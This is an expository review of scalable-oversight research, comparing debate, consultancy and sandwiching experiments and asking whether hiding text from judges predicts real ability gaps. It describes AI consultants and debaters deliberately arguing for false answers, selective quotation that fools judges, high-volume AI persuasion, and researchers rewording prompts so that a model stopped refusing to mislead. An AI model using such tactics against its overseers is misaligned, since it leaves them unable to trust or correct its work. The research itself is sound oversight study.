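# When artificial information limits on human judges predict real oversight gaps

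## What oversight experiments do and why they handicap the judge

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. Developers train current models partly on human judgement. People grade or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output they approved. This works only to the extent that the graders can tell good work from bad. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. If such judges reward code that merely looks right, training will favour it. Researchers therefore devise procedures that help the judge, usually by using other AI systems, and test whether the judge then decides correctly.

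In many of these tests, researchers make the judge weak on purpose. They withhold a text that the AI can read, set a short time limit, or choose a judge who knows little about the subject. Researchers disagree about whether the results hold for a judge who sees everything and still cannot evaluate it.

### A gap in which nothing is hidden

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. It withdrew three of them less than a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used. The manuscripts were in a public repository, so even readers who missed the error had access to the full text.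 The difficulty was in checking a specialist argument step by step, which takes skill and patience.

This is an ability gap, a difference between the AI and the judge that remains when both see the same material. An information gap would disappear if the judge saw what the AI can see. Either can produce an oversight gap, which is how far a judge's accuracy in evaluating an AI's work falls short of the accuracy someone needs.

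Cases like the OpenAI manuscripts make poor oversight experiments. Suppose a researcher gives all 722 to a panel of mathematicians, and gives half the panel an AI assistant that points out suspicious steps, to test whether the assistant makes its users more accurate. To score a verdict, the researcher needs ground truth, the known correct answer, which exists for the three withdrawn manuscripts. But if both halves of the panel accept some other manuscript, the researcher can't tell whether they are right or have all made a mistake, at least until someone with a better means of checking has gone through it. A computer-verified proof would settle the matter for that manuscript, but much of the work that people want overseen, such as advice, plans and research proposals, has no form that a computer can verify. Counting the errors that come to light later doesn't help much either, because the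 count leaves out errors that nobody was able to find.

A second obstacle used to be the lack of suitable AI systems to practise on. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) noted that no system at the time broadly exceeded human abilities. That obstacle has since shrunk a great deal, but the problem of scoring has not, and if anything it grows as the AI's work moves further beyond what experts can mark.

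### Sandwiching

Researchers usually get around the scoring problem with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, traces an earlier form of the idea to Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell in 2019. Researchers choose a task on which a model's ability falls between that of ordinary people and that of experts. The ordinary people supervise the model, and the experts only grade the result at the end.

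Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with medical advice. People with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. They can question the model, compare its answers to the same question, or train it, and they stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. Clinicians then check the model's advice. If it is bad, the researchers revise the method of supervision and start again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt without clinicians checking the results, because nobody will be able to do that checking once AI systems outperform the best experts. The non-experts are in roughly the position that everyone may later occupy, except that clinicians can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

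Most experiments simplify this. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers, and they let participants talk to the model but not retrain it. The fuller version is still used, as in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), where non-expert users guide a model as it writes a software requirements document, and an expert evaluation measures how closely the document matches what the user intended.

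Sandwiching only works if the supervisor is weak, and researchers have to ensure that themselves. Bowman and colleagues gave five people specialised exam questions and five others questions about long stories, with too little time to read the stories through. In each group, one person did far better without help than the other four, scoring 84% against 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the stories. Both also beat the model. The researchers excluded these two from the results because the design assumes participants who lack something the model can supply. With an unreliable chat assistant, the remaining eight outperformed the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The exclusion was reasonable given the experiment's purpose, but it means that the weakness under study was partly a product of selection, and a different pair of groups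 might not have shown it.

### Debate, consultancy and direct answering

A protocol is the procedure by which the AI and the judge interact before the judge decides. One question from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, illustrates the main protocols. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) quotes the question: why does a writer tell a story about his vehicle in an article? The correct answer is that he wants to make a point about what has the most impact on the economy. Suppose the wrong answer offered is that he wants to complain about the manufacturer, and the judge has not read the article.

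In direct answering, the baseline, the judge picks one of the two answers without help from the AI. A judge who sees only the wording of the answers will do little better than chance. Researchers often add a version in which the judge can read the article, to estimate the best possible score.

In consultancy, a single AI that has read the article argues for one answer. The judge can question it before deciding. Researchers usually assign the AI the correct answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half. An AI with the wrong answer might quote a passage in which the vehicle breaks down and leave out the sentence in which the author draws his economic lesson. The judge may well suspect that such a sentence exists, but can only ask the same AI about it. In Khan and colleagues' set-up, software confirms which quotations appear in the text, so the AI can quote selectively but cannot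 pass off an invented passage as genuine.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the everyday situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The comparison is imperfect because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time, which a commercial chatbot does not do. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) say the even split simulates the worst case, in which human feedback cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They concede that it probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. They also tested open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it would give anyway.

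In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, typically over several rounds, and the judge decides after reading the exchange. Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that honesty would be the winning strategy. In the example, the AI arguing for the economic answer can now show the judge the sentence that its opponent left out. Some researchers also count it as debate when one AI criticises an answer that another has proposed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses this form, giving a weaker judge a problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument about it, with nothing hidden from the judge. In that paper, consultancy is the same setup without the critic, and the model is never made to argue for a falsehood. Findings that debate beats consultancy may therefore rest on quite different comparisons, depending on which form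 of consultancy was used.

### Ways of weakening a judge

The judge in the example is weak because they don't have the article. Other handicaps remove different things, and looking at what the judge still has makes it easier to see what each experiment tests.

| Handicap | Example | What the judge still has |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the text | Judges answer questions about a story that only the AI can read (Khan and colleagues) | Normal reasoning and general knowledge, plus whatever passages the AI quotes |
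| Limit the time | Judges get five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read (Bowman and colleagues) | The text, and the skill to understand it |
| Recruit lay people | People without the relevant training answer specialised exam questions (Bowman and colleagues) | The whole question and ordinary reasoning, without the specialist knowledge |
| Use a weaker model | A less capable language model judges the arguments of a stronger one (Kenton and colleagues) | On many tasks the same material as the stronger model, with less knowledge and poorer reasoning |
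| Restrict reasoning | A model must name its answer at once, with no written working | The material, its knowledge, and any reasoning it can do without writing |
| Restrict tools | A judge must assess a program by reading it and may not run it | The program, and some skill at reading code |

Only hiding the text creates a purely informational gap. Lay judges and weaker models have real ability gaps, although these may differ in size and kind from the gap between an expert and a far more capable AI. The time limit is harder to classify, because the judge has the text but cannot make full use of it. Researchers also combine handicaps. In some of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, the judge was a weaker model that also could not see the article. An artificial limit becomes a stand-in for a real ability gap when researchers use it to draw conclusions about that gap.

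Restricting a judge's reasoning may not make it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues normally had their judge models answer immediately, but when they let the models reason in writing first, accuracy tended to fall or showed no significant change. It is therefore worth measuring a judge's weakness directly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) acknowledges that every way of creating a gap has limitations, and supports its choice of judges with three kinds of evidence: the human judges were not experts, the judge models were selected by their benchmark scores, and both had their accuracy measured before any debate. The last seems the most useful, since it shows how much room for help there was on the questions in the experiment.

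### What a stand-in might predict

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges who could not read the story chose correctly 60% of the time when they answered directly, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Someone who wants to apply these figures to judges with a real ability gap, treating the lack of access to the story as a stand-in for that gap, could be making any of four claims, which differ a good deal in strength.

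The most demanding claim is that such judges would also be right about 88% of the time with debate. A more modest claim is that they would do better with debate than deciding alone. A third is that debate would be the best of the available protocols, whatever the scores. A fourth is that the judges would make the same kinds of mistakes.

A little notation makes the relations between these claims clearer. Write A(P) for the judge's accuracy under protocol P with the artificial handicap, R(P) for the accuracy under the same protocol with a real ability gap, and D for direct answering. Then:

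- accuracy carries over if R(P) is close to A(P);
- the benefit of a protocol carries over if R(P) > R(D) wherever A(P) > A(D);
- the choice of protocol carries over if the protocol with the highest A also has the highest R.

If accuracy carries over for every protocol, with errors smaller than the differences between protocols, then the benefit and the choice of protocol carry over too, but the reverse is not true. Suppose judges with a real ability gap scored 65% alone, 55% with consultancy and 62% with debate. Debate would still be better than consultancy, as in the laboratory, but the judges would do best to ignore the AI. A ranking of debate above consultancy is therefore weak evidence that either is worth using, and an experiment that omits direct answering cannot show whether they are.

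If a task requires accuracy T and accuracy under protocol P is R(P), the oversight gap is T − R(P). This gap can't be calculated from a ranking of protocols. A ranking may be enough, though, for a developer who has already decided to use some protocol and only wants to know which.

Two groups of judges can have the same accuracy but fail for different reasons. Khan and colleagues read the 161 wrong decisions that their human judges made in the final test. In 74% of the wrong decisions under consultancy, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from an AI arguing for the wrong answer. Under debate, the most common fault, found in 67% of the wrong decisions, was that the AI arguing for the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. Judges made an invalid leap of logic in only 4% of the wrong consultancies and 2% of the wrong debates. If those proportions held for a real ability gap,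 it would make sense to train AI systems to find better evidence. But better quotations would do little for judges who had all the evidence and could not follow the argument.

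## The case for hiding information from judges

Researchers who hide a text from the judge accept that advanced AI systems will differ from people in more than what they have read. They argue that a hidden text still reproduces the difficulty a protocol has to overcome, because the judge must choose between claims they can't check alone, made by parties who know the answer and may be lying. The idea goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which introduced debate. Irving and colleagues had few systems more capable than people to test it on, so they suggested giving the debaters a source that the judge can't see and limiting how much of it they may reveal. The debaters' extra knowledge would then substitute for better reasoning.

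### What a hidden text offers the experimenter

Even a clever person can't know how a story ends if they have never read it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used science fiction stories for this reason in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In 91% of their debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. They estimated the best attainable score at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. A protocol therefore has room to improve accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, so even a fairly small experiment has a good chance of detecting one that works.

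Researchers can also adjust this information gap by changing how much of the text the debaters may quote, or remove it by giving the judge the text. They can't do the same with an ability gap, because a judge can't gain ten years of mathematical training during an experiment.

The correct answers are also easy to obtain, because no expert has to mark anything. The people who wrote the QuALITY questions had read the whole text, and other readers then answered the questions with unlimited time. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all of these readers got right and that fewer than half of a second group got right with 45 seconds to search the text.

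Hiding information also forces the judge to use the protocol. If the judge and the debaters all see the same exam question, the judge may solve it and ignore the debate, and the score then mostly reflects the judge's own knowledge. Khan and colleagues add that hiding the text lets them use the best available model as the judge. Creating an ability gap instead requires a weaker judge, and weaker models were bad at weighing arguments of any kind. If debate then fails to help, it's hard to know whether to blame the protocol or the judge. Long stories also give the debater with the wrong answer material to build a case from. On other datasets, models trained to be honest often conceded when told to defend a falsehood, which makes the judge's task trivial.

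The gap is less certain when the judge is a model. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan of the AI company Anthropic found that a model that saw only the question and two answers was right about 67% of the time. Michael and colleagues warn that the stories were probably in GPT-4's training data. Researchers therefore need to measure how accurate a model judge is unaided, as Khan and colleagues did. Their judge scored 48% on the questions they selected, about the same as guessing.

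Finally, real overseers will sometimes see only part of the material. Irving and colleagues point out that a question may come with more material than a person can take in, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky or the whole internet, and that an answer may run to a hundred pages. They propose that debaters reveal small parts of it. Large codebases and the logs of AI agents that work for days pose the same problem now. For such tasks, a judge who sees only excerpts is working as the real overseer will. The match isn't perfect, since an overseer can usually open any file, whereas a judge in these experiments can't look up a single line. But this similarity is probably the best reason to think that the results apply outside the laboratory.

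### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In the 2018 proposal, the judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, two agents debate where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues supported this assumption with an analogy from complexity theory, but thought it should be tested in each setting. The holiday example suits their approach of limiting what judges know in place of limiting how well they can think, because the judge has only overlooked some facts and sees at once why they matter.

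Language models could not yet hold such a debate, so the experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a digit from a few random pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, two programs saw the whole picture. One named the true digit and the other named a false one, and they then took turns revealing a pixel. They could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them. The judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. The researchers ran the debate with each of the nine possible false digits and counted a picture as a win for the honest program only if it beat all nine. It won on 88.9% of pictures with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the dishonest program did not have to commit to one digit in advance, these figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

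The hidden picture stood for the "big picture" that a capable AI sees and its judge does not. The result is limited evidence for debate because the baseline used random pixels. A single honest program choosing informative pixels would presumably have beaten that baseline too, but the experiment didn't test this. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, which the paper suggests happened because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater could not refute an 8 by pointing to a dark spot where the 8 would have had a line. Some true answers were therefore hard to defend because the rules excluded the evidence for them.

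### Ninety seconds with the text

The first experiments with people and stories found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers argued for right or wrong answers, using up to 500 characters per argument and attaching one to three short extracts from the passage. The judges, 194 online workers, had access to the whole passage for 90 seconds and could click on an extract to check it in the text. Some judges saw only the passage, some also saw the extracts, and some saw the passage, the extracts and the arguments.

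The extracts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve on the extracts alone. The researchers had presented long texts as a case study of one kind of question that people can't readily answer. The other kind involves dense technical material that needs expert knowledge. They said the time limit made the task more artificial than they would have liked, although limits of 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference in pilot tests.

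One possible explanation was that the two arguments did not respond to each other. The group tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) by having writers add rebuttals with further extracts. This time the researchers kept the 16 most accurate of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgement, again with access to the passage. After the second round, judges who saw only extracts were correct 74.8% of the time, and judges who also saw the arguments and rebuttals were correct 72.2% of the time. When the payment scheme gave judges more reason to abstain if unsure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain this, since team members rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.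 They also noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to real disagreement.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues then took the passage away, so their judges saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of verbatim quotation. The software highlighted these quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop.

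Human debaters stood in for future AI systems that argue well. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 25 (p = 0.04). Debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, which the researchers found promising for questions that draw on far more material than a judge could read. They thought hiding the story imitates the position of a person judging a debate between systems that know much more than the judge does.

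A judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability they finally assigned to the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. This penalises both confident mistakes and long conversations. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. The average was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy, so judges in consultancies would have scored better on average by answering 50% without listening to the consultant.

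The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months into data collection, and the mix of participants changed over time, though they ran partial checks for this. Debate also had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 seldom quoted anything new, and consultancy looked good because GPT-4 consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

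### AI debaters and verified quotes

Khan and colleagues found a gain with AI debaters that Michael and colleagues had found only with human debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Model judges that couldn't see the story were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy, compared with 48% unaided. When the same models could read the story, they were right 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore closed roughly 60% of the gap between judging unaided and judging with the story.

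The human results come from 21 judges, who gave 953 judgements on 47 questions across the different protocols. To avoid using the correct answers to choose judges, the researchers selected them from 30 recruits by how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. The unaided score of 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, because a person can't judge the same story twice. Some of the 28-point gain from debate could therefore reflect easier questions, but probably not much, since accuracy in debates without judge participation stayed between 86% and 92% across several other batches.

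These results depend on the software that verifies quotations. Irving and colleagues had already argued that debate works only if the revealed material can't be a lie. Radhakrishnan turned this into a labelling system, which Khan and colleagues adapted. When a debater marks a passage as a quotation, the software looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge sees the passage labelled as verified if there is a match and unverified if there isn't, even if the debater only made a copying error. Judges were told to trust only verified quotes, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

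To see how much this mattered, the researchers gave a model judge quotes without arguments, arguments without quotes, or both. Accuracy was highest with quotes alone and lowest with arguments alone, because without quotes the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. The arguments on balance helped that debater, but the researchers kept them because people find debates with them more natural to read.

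Supporters of the method attach particular importance to the finding that, across 20 versions of the debaters, those that won more often also produced more accurate judgements when they debated copies of themselves. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, produced less accurate judgements. If this held generally, developers could train AI systems to win debates, without knowing the right answers themselves, and expect judges to become more accurate. However, the contrast may be partly due to the judge. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that Khan and colleagues' model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. He reported that debate still improved with stronger debaters in a follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used a better calibrated judge.

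### Why the later experiments found gains

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference between their result and the earlier ones. Their debates could last as long as the judge wanted, so debaters always had to expect a rebuttal. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also had no text to skim, so they had to rely on the debate.

Later results count against the first two explanations. Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds and found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they took part in the debate. Their model judges did best after only one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. The third explanation, the lack of a text to skim, is the most plausible. A reader with 90 seconds and extracts that link to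 the right pages can learn a good deal without the arguments.

But the experiments also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus extracts with extracts alone. Khan and colleagues compared a whole debate, including quotes, with nothing, and both they and Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. In the first Parrish experiment, judges did better with extracts chosen by writers on opposite sides than with the passage alone. The prose around the extracts didn't help, and Khan and colleagues' model judge also did better without the prose. So the findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In all of them, a judge seems to benefit from seeing the evidence each side picked out.

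Results from the follow-up paper support the same conclusion. It also tested double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither side replies to the other. On easier questions, judges scored 82.5% with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with a single consultant. On harder ones, the scores were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Most of the advantage over a single consultant came from hearing both sides, and rebuttal added at most a few points.

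No experiment in this series varied only whether the text was hidden, so how much that explains the change is still a matter of inference. The judges were online workers and freelancers in one case, and competitive debaters or annotators with weeks of practice in the other. The teams also selected their questions differently, and Michael and colleagues say that their accuracy figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. A cleaner test would show the same debates to two groups of similar judges and give only one group 90 seconds with the story. If the benefit of debate disappeared in that group, it would confirm that judges gain from debate mainly when they have no other source of information.

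### The researchers' own reservations

None of these teams claims that hiding a story from judges reproduces every kind of weakness. Khan and colleagues list as a limitation that their experts and judges differ only in access to information, whereas future models may also reason better or have other skills that people lack. They also doubt that the result extends to settings without verifiable evidence. Much of what a model knows comes from its training and isn't in any text it could quote. Even in their experiment, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes in 26% of the wrong debate decisions. The models had also been trained to be honest, so a deceptive model might behave differently.

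Michael and colleagues are similarly cautious about differences in reasoning and persuasion. They add that some expertise may not be reducible to a few quotable facts. An experienced specialist may recognise a pattern from thousands of cases without being able to cite the evidence for it. Their judges also had no prior opinion about the stories, so the results don't show whether debate can change the mind of someone who starts out confident and wrong. Irving and colleagues had worried about this too, and about arguments that rest on concepts the judge doesn't understand.

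The main defence of hiding text is partly that it suited the models available at the time. Radhakrishnan thought ability gaps would probably matter more eventually, but that information gaps plausibly involve similar dynamics and were easier to study with the models of 2023. Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, called hidden information "a pretty good setup for this now" in an online reply to a critic, while agreeing that QuALITY is a narrow test. The team had tried debate without hidden text, but it didn't work with the models then available. They said they planned to move from information gaps to ability gaps next, and their paper recommends returning to weaker judges once a new generation of models appears.

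Valentine also said he could change his mind if he saw GPT-4 judge debates between GPT-5 debaters with nothing hidden, on tasks where GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4. If debate did not raise GPT-4's accuracy, he would count it as evidence against debate. When he wrote, nobody outside OpenAI could run that test. Models much more capable than GPT-4 are now widely available, and researchers have begun to run experiments of this kind, including in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

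## The case that hidden information tests the wrong weakness

Critics of hidden-text experiments accept that debate often helps the judges. They object that a judge who hasn't read a story can usually reason about it as well as the debaters can, and only needs to find out what it says. Kenton and colleagues call such a judge "artificially" limited. They expect advanced AI systems to surpass people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and argue that the gap between judges and debaters in an experiment should ideally come from abilities like these as well as from information.

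### Fetching evidence and judging arguments

A judge without the story also knows that a text exists, that they could understand it, and that some passage in it probably answers the question. One verified quote can then settle the question. In the earlier example about the writer's vehicle, a judge who reads the sentence containing the economic lesson has little left to evaluate. Michael similarly said in his talk that certified quotes provide "some ground truth".

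Verifying a quote is often enough to answer a question about a story, but it doesn't show whether a proof is correct. Suppose a debater shows a lay judge the line with the sign error in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts. The judge can confirm that the line is in the manuscript, but can't tell which sign is correct. If the opponent replies that the sign follows from a convention introduced ten pages earlier, the judge has to choose between two explanations without being able to follow either.

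A protocol may therefore score well on hidden text because it gives the judge evidence, even if it doesn't help anyone evaluate a hard argument. Some experimental results fit this reading. Khan and colleagues' model judge, for instance, was most accurate when it saw quotes and no arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. The paper offers this as an explanation for why its model judges, which probably knew the relevant facts from training, mostly gained little. Its human judges did gain, although nobody withheld a text from them. But the questions were about unfamiliar technologies, and the paper describes them as simple in structure and difficult because of their specialist content, so the debaters could have helped just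 by supplying facts.

The usual baselines make it hard to separate these effects. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that in a hidden-text experiment, a judge who answers directly sees less information than one who reads a debate. The difference between their scores therefore includes the benefit of the extra information. Comparing debate with consultancy partly avoids this problem, but consultancy is an easy baseline to beat.

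Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much a protocol rewards an AI for arguing for the truth. Let p_T be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p_F the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after an AI has argued for that one instead. The score is

log p_T − log p_F

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A score of zero would mean that lying works as well as honesty. The score makes protocols easier to compare, but it doesn't answer the critics' objection, because a protocol that only fetched the decisive quote would also score highly.

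But this objection can be overstated. Judges in these experiments have to weigh genuine quotes that each side has selected to support its case, and they sometimes reach the wrong answer. Supporters of debate also regard fetching evidence as part of how it should work. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman said that debaters should back factual claims with evidence suited to the task, such as links to scientific papers or code that the judge can run. This seems a good answer when the judge can use the evidence, but it is less convincing when the judge can't tell what the evidence proves.

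### The exchange over Khan's abstract

Khan and colleagues wrote in their abstract that debate "consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions". An online commenter who liked the paper thought this was overstated and wanted the claim restricted to QuALITY and to debaters who know more than judges of otherwise similar ability. In the commenter's view, researchers who use hidden-text debate effectively assume that the AI and the judge are equally smart.

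The commenter also thought that debate had failed on several other tasks. If so, the researchers had found a task where debate works, which is weaker evidence for debate than choosing an interesting task in advance and finding that debate works on it. As a more natural test, the commenter suggested having a notably weaker model judge debates about physics questions, with its own attempts at the questions as the baseline.

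Valentine agreed to add caveats to the abstract and explained what had gone wrong on the other tasks. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, the transcripts mostly added noise on questions it could already answer, and the debaters couldn't make valid arguments on the questions it couldn't answer. He didn't consider these failures strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on those tasks. The commenter called the paper's choices reasonable.

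So they disagreed mainly about how far to generalise. The commenter's point about selection seems right about any headline figure from QuALITY. When researchers settle on a task after others have failed, a good result shows that debate can work but is a poor guide to how often it will.

### Non-programmers and the output of code

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes the most direct early attempt to replace the hidden text with a real gap in expertise. Khan, Michael, Bowman and other collaborators on the New York University project wanted to know whether people who had never programmed could judge questions about code with the help of AI debaters. If so, experts might be able to supervise AI systems that understand things no human does.

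For each question, the judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs. One output was correct, and GPT-4 had invented the other to look plausible. One function split a text into sentences and counted those beginning with the word "I". The input was "Hello world" and the possible outputs were 0 and 1. The judge could see everything needed to work out the answer, and also had a search engine.

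Five non-programmers who had already worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments took part in two pilots. In each pilot, every participant judged two debates and two consultancies. The consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer.

| | Pilot 1 | Pilot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Questions | Easier (from the HumanEval dataset) | Harder (from the APPS dataset) |
| Correct verdicts with debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
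| Correct verdicts with consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average probability on the correct answer, honest consultant | 84% | 65.6% |
| Average probability on the correct answer, dishonest consultant | 80% | 87.5% |

Debate did slightly worse than consultancy overall, with 16 correct verdicts against 19, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size in so few sessions. The weakness of the lies was a more telling problem. In the "Hello world" case, the consultant defending the answer 1 appealed to the function's "abstract" logic and to a metaphorical reading of how sentences begin. The judge repeatedly asked for a justification, got no solid one and concluded that the answer was wrong. Another judge caught a debater arguing for its opponent's answer. A third worked through the computation step by step and solved it without needing to trust anyone.

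The team moved to harder questions because the judges had done so well against lone consultants. They also switched to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading the judge. They removed those hints, but on easy questions the model still often refused or switched to the correct side. It was more willing to defend a wrong answer on hard questions, where it was less sure of the right one, but the honest debater also made more mistakes on those questions. The team gave both sides a step-by-step record of what the code did, and another copy of the model altered the dishonest side's version to support the false answer. This helped only a little, and one consultant in the second pilot claimed that 14 is less than 5.

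The researchers stopped because the models wouldn't or couldn't argue well for falsehoods on easy questions, and both sides were unreliable on hard ones.

A smaller observation supports the critics' claim about judges who know what they are missing. The judges without programming knowledge rarely used the search engine, and usually searched poorly when they did. Several times they searched only for a variable's name, not realising that a programmer can name a variable almost anything. Someone who can't program may not know which part of an explanation needs checking, or how to check it, whereas a reader without a story knows to ask for the relevant passage.

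### Can a dishonest adviser fool the judge?

The postmortem argues that the experiment wasn't a valid test of the situation that worries safety researchers, in which an AI can exploit a large gap in expertise, so it doesn't treat the pilots as evidence against debate. Consultancy served as both a baseline and a check on whether the test was valid. A lone dishonest consultant should often be able to fool the judge if the gap is dangerous, and if it can't, debate has little to protect the judge from.

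The published averages show that the pilots clearly failed this check. They imply that five of the ten consultants in the first pilot were dishonest, but only two of the ten in the second. Those two left the judge 87.5% confident in the correct answer on average, so each must have left the judge at least 75% confident. The judges' only mistake with a consultant therefore came when the consultant was honest, and dishonest consultants fooled nobody in seven attempts. Seven attempts is a small sample. Even if dishonest consultants really succeeded a third of the time, they would fail all seven attempts in about 6% of such experiments. But the result gives no sign that the models could exploit the judges.

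It is useful to look at the dishonest consultants separately because overall accuracy can conceal the problem. With an even split between honest and dishonest consultants,

accuracy = ½h + ½(1 − f)

where h is the judge's accuracy with an honest consultant and f is how often a dishonest one fools the judge. An accuracy of 75% could mean that judges always believe honest consultants and fall for half the lies (h = 1, f = 0.5). It could also mean that they never fall for a lie and reject half of the honest advice (h = 0.5, f = 0). Only the first describes a judge whom a dishonest AI can exploit.

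Supporters of debate can't quite use this reasoning to dismiss every disappointing result, though a sceptic might say they can. If dishonest consultants had regularly fooled the non-programmers and debate still hadn't helped, the result would have counted against debate by the same test.

Hidden-text experiments can pass the test. For example, human consultants defending wrong answers fooled 40% of Michael and colleagues' judges. But the consultants could do this by leaving out parts of the story, so the judges were vulnerable, but not necessarily in the way an expertise gap would make them. Passing the test seems necessary for a useful experiment, but the test alone can't distinguish an information gap from an ability gap.

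### More persuasive models

The postmortem called for models that researchers had deliberately made persuasive when wrong. AI systems have since become much better at persuasion in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people could change strangers' views on British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. It still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had studied and practised against it.

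The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. When the researchers restricted the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other party had lied barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

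This removes less of the NYU team's obstacle than it might seem to. A policy question has no answer key, and a persuader whose first argument fails can move on to another. But a consultant who says that a function returns 1 has to account for particular steps, and the judge can keep asking about the step that makes no sense. Making many claims may even backfire there, because it creates more chances for a contradiction. Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in opinion, so their results can't show how well the same models would defend a false technical answer.

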